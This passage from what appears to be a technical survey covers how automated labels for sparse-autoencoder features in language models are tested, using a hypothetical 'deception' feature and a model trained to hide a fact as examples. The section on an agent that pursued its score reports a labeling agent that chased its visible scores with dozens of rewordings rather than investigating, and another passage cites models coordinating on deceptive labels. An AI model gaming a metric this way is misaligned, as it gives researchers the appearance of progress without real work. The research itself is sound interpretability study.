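It is 0 when P and Q are the same. If P gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and Q gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. Ablation scoring uses a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares P and Q with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Atkinson and Feucht give the ablation score as

1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

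Here m(x) is the model's next-token probabilities on text x, s(x) is the activations the label predicts for neuron n, and μ is the neuron's mean activation. The JSD is averaged over tokens and texts. The bottom of the fraction measures the damage from replacing the neuron's activations with the constant μ. If that damage is 0.020 and the damage from using the label's predictions is 0.005, the score is 0.75. A label that does only as well as the constant scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

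Unlike a correlation, this score penalizes a wrong prediction only as much as the error changes the output. But it doesn't test what the neuron does to the output. Any label that leads to correct activation predictions scores 1, whether the neuron then makes the model write "swear", "office" or a comma. Ablation scoring also takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

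EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* extends the idea to a whole SAE. If every label were accurate, a language model could use the labels to predict feature activations in place of the encoder. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, this substitution almost completely destroyed the model's performance. About 50 of the SAE's 131,000 features were active on a given token, and Llama 3.1 8B, reading the labels, identified only about 40% of those. It correctly classified about 90% of the inactive features, which left roughly 13,000 false positives per token. For features known to be active, the predicted strengths had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true ones.

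The same experiments give some support to the view that weak activations matter less. When EleutherAI kept only the strongest 20% of the features active on each token, the difference between the resulting output and the original model's was within an order of magnitude of the difference with the full SAE. This support is limited because the full SAE already lowers the model's performance significantly.

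### Swapping in an activation from another input

Huang and colleagues designed a test in which the label has to predict a particular answer. Take the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model completes with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. This is an interchange intervention. Let b be the first prompt (the base), s the second (the source), and z the neuron's activation on s. The label passes if

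τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

for every pair of prompts, where M_{a←z}(b) is the model running on b with neuron a set to z, and τ reads off the answer. The share of pairs for which the equation holds is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The swapped value is one the neuron takes on another input, so this test avoids the unnaturally large activations that steering can involve. The test requires a task that the model performs perfectly and whose answer depends on the concept. Huang and colleagues wrote such tasks for numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

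They swapped both single neurons and groups of neurons. They chose the groups in three ways: by GPT-4's labels, at random, and by how selectively the neurons fired on words for the concept. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label affected the answer about as much as the random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but still much worse than those chosen by how selectively they fired. This result isn't surprising, because Huang and colleagues had already found that the labels had low precision and recall.

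Selecting neurons by their activations worked, which shows that activations can be useful evidence about causes and that much of this evidence was lost when GPT-4 put it into words. The comparison somewhat favors selection by activation, because it used activations on the test prompts themselves. Selection also worked only for large groups of neurons. In the first layer, the most selective 20% of neurons, or 1,280 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

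A failed swap is therefore hard to interpret. The label may be wrong, or many other neurons may carry the same information and outweigh the one that was swapped. A successful swap is much stronger evidence, as Huang and colleagues point out, because few wrong labels would predict the exact answer.

To test feature 7214, the invented feature that fires on liars' answers, a researcher could write two versions of a scene. In one, the husband spent the evening at the office, and in the other, at a casino. In both, his wife accuses him of lying, he replies that he was at the office, and the prompt ends "What he told her was". A model that follows the story should answer "true" in the first version and "false" in the second. The researcher would then copy the feature's activation on the husband's reply from the casino version into the office version. If the answer changed to "false", the model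 would be using the feature to keep track of whether he lied. If the feature represented only accusations, its activation should be about the same in both versions, so copying it should not change the answer.

### Steering the model and reading what it writes

Most features don't come with a task like this. Paulo and colleagues developed a more general test, intervention scoring, which checks whether steering a feature produces text that fits its label. For a label z, the score is

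S = E[ln p(z | steered text)] − E[ln p(z | normal text)]

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the label after reading the text. The scorer completes a sentence that describes the passage as containing an amplified amount of something. If steering raises the average log probability of the label by 2, then S = 2, and the label has become about seven times as likely.

Stronger steering can make this test too easy. If an experimenter pushes a feature so hard that the model writes only the word "Asia", the label "Asia" will get an excellent score, but almost any direction might produce some repeated word if pushed that hard. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength, defined as the average KL divergence between the model's normal and steered next-token probabilities. They adjust the push on each feature until the divergence reaches the chosen value,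 usually to within 10%. The features then change the model's predictions by similar amounts, though some may need a much harder push than others.

For this test, an explainer writes each label based on which tokens become more likely when the researchers increase the feature's activation, rather than on patterns in the texts that activate it. The researchers then steer the model on 30 other prompts and let it generate up to eight tokens on each.

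In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature made the model write words about reputation, although its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6. Such a feature is easier to name by what it does than by what triggers it. This makes sense late in a network, where a feature may summarize a lot of earlier computation but have a simple effect on the next word. In early layers, intervention scores were low and had little correlation with fuzzing scores.

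Paulo and colleagues gave each feature two labels, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, the other written from its effects and scored by intervention. The negative correlation between the scores shows that features with easily described triggers are not especially likely to have easily described effects. It doesn't show that accurate input labels predict effects badly, because the researchers didn't test those labels by intervention.

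### Labels written from a feature's effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither the inputs nor the output gives a good label alone. Together they suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Someone who saw only the output label might think that the model was representing violence when it read about a takeover bid.

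Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of writing labels from effects. The cheaper one, vocabulary projection, doesn't run the model on any text. A language model computes its next-token scores, called logits, by multiplying the final activation vector by an unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. Applying the same step to a feature's direction d gives

w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before W_U. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the smallest to those it suppresses. An explainer reads the top and bottom 50 and writes a label.

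The calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output. If later layers transform the feature's direction, the projection can miss its effect, which may be why these labels predicted effects poorly in early layers and better in later ones. The second method, TokenChange, includes the later layers by running the model on 32 short texts with and without the feature set to a high value. It then gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose logits changed most.

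The researchers tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five have a higher average activation than the other five. In the output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature and with each of two random features, at several strengths set by KL divergence. Another language model then has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

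The table gives the percentage of SAE feature labels that passed each test, for the residual streams of two models. "Combined evidence" means that one explainer saw the data from all three methods, and "joined labels" means that the researchers put the three finished labels side by side.

| Source of the label | Gemma 2 2B, input | Gemma 2 2B, output | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output |
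|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
| Combined evidence | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| Joined labels | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 |

On Gemma, each kind of label did best on the test that matched the evidence it was made from, and combining the evidence raised scores on both tests by 8 to 10 points over the best single method. On Llama, however, labels from top-activating examples predicted effects as well as TokenChange labels did and better than vocabulary projection labels did, and combining the evidence didn't help on the output test. The low input scores on Llama may come partly from the pass rule, under which a label fails if the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences.

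The gap was largest for neurons in a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Choi and colleagues had written several candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time but the output test only 39.0% of the time, not far above guessing. Choosing labels by how well they predict activations evidently did little to make them predict effects. But labels from vocabulary projection passed the output test only 45.8% of the time on the same neurons, so these neurons' effects may be hard to describe by any method.

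Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input labels, which come from top-activating examples, with output labels, which come from vocabulary projection, for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two labels were similar. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. A typical example was a feature whose input label was about notable places and organizations and whose output label was about self-reflection and purpose. These features had unusually good labels, so disagreement may be more common among other features.

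Labels written from effects can also cover features that have no top-activating examples. The researchers took SAE features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote about 1,600 prompts for each, based on the tokens it promoted or suppressed. Of these features, 62% in the residual stream and 9% in the MLP layers fired on at least one prompt, usually one with a single word after the start-of-text marker. This shows that the features can fire, but it's weak evidence for what they mean, because with 1,600 prompts a feature has many chances to fire for an unrelated reason.

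An output label can also mislead. Suppose vocabulary projection showed that feature 7214 promotes "swear", "honestly" and "promise". An explainer that saw only those words might label the feature "sincerity", although a liar under suspicion would use them too. Both methods describe effects through single tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that this works badly for some features. A disposition to mislead someone over a long conversation probably has no characteristic token.

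### Can activations predict what an intervention will do?

Researchers often skip the label and rank features by how closely their activations follow a behavior, then steer or ablate the features at the top. Guo and colleagues prove that such a ranking can't, in general, determine what the intervention will do. The idea behind the proof fits in two dimensions. Suppose that activations have the form (x₁, x₂), but x₂ is 0 on every text in the corpus. Consider two models with outputs

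F(x) = x₁ and G(x) = x₁ + 5x₂

The two models behave identically on the whole corpus, so every statistic computed from their activations and outputs is the same for both. But if an experimenter adds 1 to x₂, F's output doesn't change and G's rises by 5.

Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a limited set of texts covers few of them. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in a group. The activations from eleven prompts can vary along at most ten directions, and typically almost all of a steering edit lay outside them. A larger set of texts would cover more directions, but steering can still produce activations that no text produces.

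Anyone with access to the model's weights has more to go on. The gradient ∇F shows how the output responds to a small change in each activation. If an intervention adds Δ to the activation vector H, its approximate effect is

α = E[Δ · ∇F(H)]

which takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with one from a linear probe fitted to the activations, using four models and tasks such as naming a country's language. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of the cases where anything changed. The probe managed 17% to 35%.

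The probe looks worse than chance partly because of how the researchers scored it. It used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on this scoring. In 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with once for the size of the probe's coefficient and three times for a more elaborate activation-based statistic.

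In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by the activation-based statistic barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The authors selected this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Two other papers support this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behavior gives worse steering than other choices, across several methods and tasks. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an output score, which measures whether the feature promotes the tokens listed in its vocabulary projection. Dropping low-scoring features improved steering in two Gemma models, with random dropping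 as the comparison.

This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that selecting neurons by activation worked well. They swapped in natural values for hundreds of neurons at once and checked only whether the answer changed as predicted. Activation evidence can help a researcher find the right part of a network without showing what one feature in it will do when someone changes its activation.

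### Effects that come from the steering

The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but steering often makes large ones. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features when they steered each one at about its highest observed activation. At five times that level, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Steering that hard tests the model in a state it may never enter by itself.

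Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how a feature's label can depend on the steering strength. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, they studied a feature whose top-activating examples were statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The natural label was "AI self-disclaimer". They steered the feature while asking the model questions like "Are you sentient?" and counted the responses that contained a disclaimer.

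| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature down made disclaimers disappear, but so did turning it up. Someone who only turned it down would take the result as support for the label. If the label were right, though, turning the feature up should have produced more disclaimers. At +500 the model instead wrote lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Someone who saw only that result might label the feature "introspection", or even take the sentence as a report about the model's inner life.

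Much of this text was badly degraded. At +500, only 12 of 96 responses were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic checks for broken text reported no problems. A +500 push is about a third of the average length of the activation vectors in that layer, so some damage is expected.

A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of responses, and every response used a collective "we", up from 6%. Nearly 89% of these responses were still intact by the same standard, so the switch isn't always a symptom of breakdown. Coherent switches may be rare, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent case. However, many of those features produced broken text at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

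When the researchers steered Qwen along 50 random directions, as strongly as when they suppressed a real feature, its vocabulary narrowed about as much. Qwen also changed the subject, for example to the philosophy of mathematics. A change of topic after steering is therefore not enough to show that the feature represents the new topic. The effect also has to differ from that of a control that steers equally strongly along random directions.

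Steering one feature at a time can also miss a role that several features share. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could suppress individually, at a coefficient of −500, without spoiling its recipes or car-repair instructions. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 responses kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matched size and none of 360 for other sets of three features. The single-feature tests didn't show this effect, probably because the other two features made up for the suppressed one.

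A mistake in the experiment can have the same result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes steering code that assumed a learned direction pointed the same way as the true feature in a small artificial model. In one check, the direction pointed the opposite way, so the code pushed the output below zero and a ReLU set it to 0. The measured effect was exactly 0, although the feature did have an effect.

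Even a clean effect may not carry over to other texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a feature can make a coherent contribution without promoting the same tokens everywhere. The "war" feature could be an example if it completed "trade war" in one text and "price war" in another. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), steering one feature also rarely has only the intended effect. The side effects are partly predictable from statistics such as which other features tend to fire with it, so an experimenter can avoid steering some of the worst features before intervening.

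### Several labels for one effect

Intervention can sometimes distinguish meanings that top-activating examples can't. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) worked with image models, where they could turn edited activations back into pictures. Two features fired on nearly the same regions of nearly the same images. Changing one added or removed a pattern, while changing the other made the pattern denser or sparser.

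To measure how much such pictures help, Gu and colleagues also asked a language model which of two new images would activate a feature more. For one set of bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the top-activating examples, and 68.2% after also seeing the edited pictures. Adding edited pictures improved accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons across datasets and models, usually by one or two points. For the bird photographs, adding unedited images with low activations instead improved predictions more, raising accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%.

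Suppose that steering feature 7214 makes the model continue a neutral prompt with a scene in which a wife accuses her husband and he lies to her. The labels "deception", "accusations in dialogue" and "denials" all predict this, so the effect doesn't help us choose between them. All three would pass Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, because it compares the steered text with text from two random features, which might be about football and tax law. The test would be harder if it used text from 7214's closest neighbors instead of random features.

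The label "the model is deceiving" is harder still to test. An experimenter could raise feature 7214's activation while the model answers factual questions, and the model might start giving false answers. That would fit the label, but a feature for stories about liars could do the same by making the model continue as if a liar were speaking. The false answers would show that the feature can cause false statements at that steering strength, but not that it is active when the model misleads someone without steering.

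Ablation comes closer to showing what the feature does, because it removes an activation that the model produced itself. If the model that researchers trained to hide a fact admits it when they set feature 7214 to zero, the feature plays some part in the denial. To check whether the feature is just for denials, the researchers could ask a question whose true answer is no, such as whether Paris is in Spain, and ablate 7214 while the model answers. If the model stops denying that too, "denials" is the better label. If only the dishonest denial changes, the case for "the model is deceiving" becomes much stronger.

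Nobody would run that comparison without first suspecting that feature 7214 is about denials. Every intervention test includes choices of this kind. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used open-ended prompts such as "I think" and read up to 25 tokens, Paulo and colleagues read up to eight, and Guo and colleagues tracked the probability of one correct answer. A feature that affects whether a model admits to a mistake at the end of a long programming task could have no visible effect in any of these tests. TokenChange comes closest to a search without a hypothesis, since it ranks every token in the vocabulary, but an explainer still has to turn the top-ranked tokens into a concept, using the same vocabulary and expectations it brings to top-activating examples.

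## Can a label be repaired by testing and revising it?

An explainer that writes one label from one set of examples doesn't test whether the label is right. Some newer systems test their first label by writing texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and others that shouldn't. They run the model on these texts and revise the label when the activations don't match it. For feature 7214, such a system could write the con artist and broken vase scenes itself.

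### Proposing, testing and revising

Researchers first used the approach on image models. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues presented MAIA, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the agent can retrieve the images that most strongly activate a neuron, generate new images from a description, edit an image, and log each result before planning the next experiment.

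The researchers compared MAIA's labels with those from a one-step method and from people using the same tools. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. Another copy of GPT-4 then read each label and picked, from all 42 prompts, those most and least likely to activate the neuron, so each label's score also depended on prompts written for the other two labels. On artificial neurons whose correct labels were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to the one-step labels and slightly preferred them to the human ones.

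Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a similar loop for language models, with GPT-5 in every role:

1. Read the feature's ten strongest examples and propose four labels.
2. For each label, write a text that should activate the feature, and measure the activation.
3. Accept the label, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try another text.
4. Combine the accepted labels into one description.

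One feature in Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using n't" on Neuronpedia. The testing loop found no activation on "won't" or "don't" and narrowed the label to "can't". For a feature about locks in computer code, the loop found activations on Python, C++ and Java but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

Han and colleagues compared these labels with Neuronpedia-style labels, also written by GPT-5, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They had a language model write sentences from each label and counted how many reached at least half of the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over the twelve layers, the share was 0.59 for these labels and 0.30 for the Neuronpedia-style ones. The correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out examples improved much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

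The first measure favors narrow labels. If a feature fires on locks in three programming languages, the label "Python locks" can still get a perfect score, because nobody tests the other two languages. The loop also accepts labels when they produce strong activations, which is nearly what the first measure counts. The smaller gain is therefore a better guide to how much the labels improved.

Another approach is to train the explainer on activation feedback so that its first label is better. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labeled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all, and the trained explainer instead identified it as the programming language Dart. Another feature, which had been labeled as third-person singular verbs, turned out to fire on the word "Hates" in film titles.

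### Choosing counterexamples

How much a loop can correct depends on the texts it tests. A system checking the label "deception" for feature 7214 might use a recipe as a text that shouldn't activate the feature. But a recipe wouldn't activate it if the right label were "accusations in dialogue" either, so the test can't distinguish the two labels. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They found that these exposed wrong labels more effectively. Their explainer also splits a label into components and refines it along a tree of alternatives, so a label can cover several meanings. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues count success on close negatives as stronger evidence for a label than success on ordinary unseen text.

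In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used counterexamples to test labels about a model's reasoning. Researchers often find reasoning features by comparing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text, but the two also differ in wording and style. In one test, the team inserted suspect tokens into other text to see whether the tokens alone activated the feature. In another, they had a language model write counterexamples. The version published at ICML, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that in the settings studied, SAEs can favor simple cues that accompany reasoning. A researcher could run the insertion test on feature 7214 by adding "I swear" to a weather report.

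A text that fails to activate a feature doesn't always show that the label is wrong. Tian and colleagues found features that had high-scoring labels but often didn't activate on texts closely resembling their own examples. If a revision loop treats every such failure as an error in the label, it will keep narrowing the label to exclude the texts the feature misses. The resulting label may be accurate but odd. For example, one of Han and colleagues' descriptions covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster".

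### An agent that pursued its score

Parkhamchuk and Payne started by checking the labels that Paulo and colleagues' pipeline gave to the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They judged that 19 of the labels (38%) failed. Seven covered the feature's activations badly, and another seven described what triggers the feature when its effect on the output would have been a better description. Two were factually wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or too long, such as an 89-word list that they replaced with 14 words. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so the first 50 should be about as good as a random sample, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the researchers' standards, since they counted a correct but unreadable label as a failure.

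They then built an agent to fix these problems, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent could sample weak activations, steer the model under study, and write pairs of texts that differ in one respect. It could also try to disprove its own label. For a feature that seemed to be about videos, it wrote sentences about music videos, saw no activation, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence. For another feature, it replaced an incorrect label about the word "on" with one about television.

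On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding, compared with 83.8% for the pipeline's. Each method had the best label for 13 features. The agent could see its scores as it worked, and it often tried to raise them instead of investigating further. On one feature it tested four theories in five rounds, then tried 45 rewordings for a gain of about two percentage points. It rarely used steering, which doesn't raise these scores. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the best-scoring label beat both the agent and the pipeline.

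This is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, because their large gain was on sentences written from the label, which Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't measure. Han and colleagues' gain on predicting activations was also small, and they used a stronger model. The agent is also expensive. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or at least $390,000 for a million features, compared with $200 for Paulo and colleagues' one-step labels.

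### A bad label or a bad feature?

Revising a label won't help if the feature itself has no coherent pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for telling poor labels apart from incoherent features. Since nobody knows the correct labels, the tool uses agreement as a substitute. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) label each feature, and each label gets a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score.

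To measure agreement, the software splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A phrase from a label with p phrases has weight 1/p, so that wordy labels don't count more. If N explainers took part and n_k of them contributed to group k, the agreement score is

S = (1/N) Σ_k [(n_k − 1) / (N − 1)] × (total weight of the phrases in group k)

Suppose one explainer labels feature 7214 "lies", a second "accusations", and a third "lies and accusations". The "lies" and "accusations" groups each contain phrases from two explainers and have a total weight of 1.5, so S = (1/3)(½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5) = 0.5. If all three explainers wrote "deception", S would be 1.

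An expert looks at this evidence and the feature's examples, and places each feature in one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels fit the examples | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Explainer |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |
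| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | SAE |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE |

Incoherent splitting is easy to miss when someone reads one feature at a time. For example, one feature fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another fired on "state". Both had reasonable labels, but together they seemed to divide words starting with "sta" arbitrarily.

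Three experts used the tool to categorize all 16,384 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours and assigned final categories by hand to between 85 and 106 features. A classifier trained on their judgments sorted the rest. In the results, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy. Only 5% to 9% had explanations that missed syntax or context, which suggests that better labeling would fix few of the failures.

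The exact percentages are uncertain because the classifier did most of the sorting. One of the paper's authors, with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8, sorted 233 of the features again as a reference. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this reference by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the five categories. The experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference features included many hard cases, so the classifier may have done better on the others.

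Label scores alone were a poor way to find noisy features. A rule that used default cutoffs and no human judgment classified 58% of the reference set's noisy features as well-explained and correctly identified only 10%. The experts identified 67% to 87%, counting those the classifier identified.

### When the explainers share a bias

Agreement helps when one explainer misreads the examples and the others don't. It can't add information that the examples lack. Let D be the examples that the explainers read, and L their labels. The explainers see nothing else of the feature, so

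P(L | D, feature) = P(L | D)

If two features would produce the same top-activating examples, labels written from those examples add no evidence about which of the two was labeled. Three explainers that read the 20 scenes for feature 7214 might all write "deception" and get an agreement score of 1, but they would write the same label if the feature tracked accusations and produced the same 20 scenes. Explainers may also agree because models trained on similar text are likely to prefer the same familiar concept.

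Because explainers can share biases, Kim and colleagues also use the label scores. But Llama wrote one of the three labels and also did the judging for fuzzing and detection. Kim and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions about passages leave less room for a model to favor its own work. That is reasonable, but such questions don't help if no passage contains an accusation without a lie. They also cite an experiment in which language models coordinated on deceptive labels, which would make agreement misleading.

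Agreement can also influence the human experts. One of them read the shared phrases before the examples, and later changed the ratings of three features to "well-explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first answer one sees. In one case, though, the shared phrase was "missing" and the examples included "citation omitted", so the expert may have been right to change the rating. Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature fired, which the tool doesn't allow.

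### Testing until something fits

A loop that keeps testing new labels will eventually find one that passes by luck. Suppose the loop accepts any label whose first three test texts all activate the feature. A label whose texts activate the feature only half the time passes with probability 1/8. If the loop tries four such labels, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%.

Checking a single label repeatedly causes a similar problem. An ordinary statistical test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. If the tester instead checks the result at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it looks significant, the rate rises to about 19%.

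Anytime-valid tests solve this with e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (that there is no real effect) is true. Its chance of reaching 20 is then at most 1/20. A tester can build one by betting against the null hypothesis. Each bet uses a pair of texts, one that fits the label and a near miss that doesn't, and the null hypothesis is that the feature is equally likely to fire harder on either. The tester starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the feature fires harder on the text that fits, and multiplies it by 0.5 otherwise. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every pair and stop at any time. Eight successes in a row are enough to pass 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

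Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses e-values to test whether ablating a feature affects how well GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Of 89 candidate features, six passed, and five of those had published descriptions that fit the task. Another method, which compares features with artificial copies called knockoffs, selected none of the 89 on the same data. The tests measured the features' effects, so they don't show that the descriptions are correct, but a researcher could test labels the same way.

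Checking one label repeatedly requires a different correction from testing many labels. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that anytime validity covers repeated checks of one hypothesis, but not tests of many hypotheses. Each revised label is a new hypothesis and needs new texts, since the old ones helped to shape it. To keep the risk of accepting any false label at 5% across 20 labels, a tester could require an e-value of 400 for each, or 15 successes in a row in the example above. Khera instead limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Under that rule, six of 89 candidates pass if each has an e-value of at least 89 / (6 × 0.05), about 297. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that the usual label scores include no such correction.

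Deliberately looking for counterexamples also distorts a label's measured accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a correction for experiments that intervene on a model, and it works for label tests too. Suppose that 1% of the texts in a collection contain lies that nobody challenges, and a researcher draws half the test from the whole collection and half from only the texts with unchallenged lies. Those texts then make up 50.5% of the test. Giving each of them a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and every other text a weight of 2 restores the original proportions. In a test of 1,000 texts, the researcher sees about 505 with unchallenged lies instead of about ten, and can still estimate how often the label is right on the whole collection.

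### Labels that nobody proposed

These corrections apply only to the labels and texts that someone thought to try. The label "deception" could pass a long series of tests on feature 7214 if nobody thinks of "accusations in dialogue" and every lie in the test texts is followed by an accusation. If the tester tried even one unchallenged lie and the feature did not activate, they would have reason to doubt "deception" even without another label to replace it, and the failure might suggest one.

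Some agents now look for features as well as labeling them. In *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, an agent tests competing labels with targeted prompts, and its labels are better than those written in one step. The agent also writes sets of prompts and looks for features that distinguish between the sets. This could find features that would take a long time to reach by working through a list, but the search starts from distinctions the agent has already thought of.

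An agent that proposed the label "the model is deceiving" for feature 7214 could refute it by writing test texts, but could not confirm it that way. Confirming it would require the hidden-fact test, which uses a model trained to hide something.

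## Can a feature be named without looking at its inputs and outputs?

The labels so far are based on the texts that activate a feature, or on what changes when someone alters it. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get for a hidden aim, because a model trained to conceal something may rarely reveal it in text. Reading a feature's meaning directly from the network would help. Several recent methods seem to do this, although there is a simple argument that it can't be done.

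### The argument

1. Training an SAE fixes its features only up to renaming, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning.
2. A name such as "deception" relates a feature to something other than itself, such as lies in a text or false statements in an answer.
3. Evidence for such a relation has to come from what makes the feature fire or from what the feature changes.

If all three points hold, nobody can name a feature without learning something about its causes or effects.

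The point about renaming leaves a gap. Reordering the features doesn't change their directions, and a direction might carry meaning by itself. Rotating the whole network shows that it doesn't. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity, and replace every vector x in the residual stream with Rx. Each matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes W_in Rᵀ, and each matrix W_out that writes to it becomes R W_out. The next computation then receives

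W_in Rᵀ R x = W_in x

which is what it received before, so the model writes exactly the same text. (This is exact for models such as Llama, whose normalization step depends only on a vector's length once someone moves the learned scale factors into W_in.) A feature's direction d has meanwhile become Rd. Some rotation turns any direction into any other, so the numbers in d are compatible with any meaning at all. What feature 7214 means depends on how the rest of the network produces and uses its direction.

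### Four kinds of dependence

The claim that a name depends on inputs and outputs could mean several things, and the argument supports only some of them.

| The name depends on | What this would mean for feature 7214 | Does the argument show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples marked for behavior | Someone first sorted texts or answers into honest and dishonest ones | No |
| The model's visible behavior | Someone watched what the model wrote | No |
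| The feature's own causes and effects | Someone learned what makes the feature fire or what it changes, perhaps indirectly | Yes |
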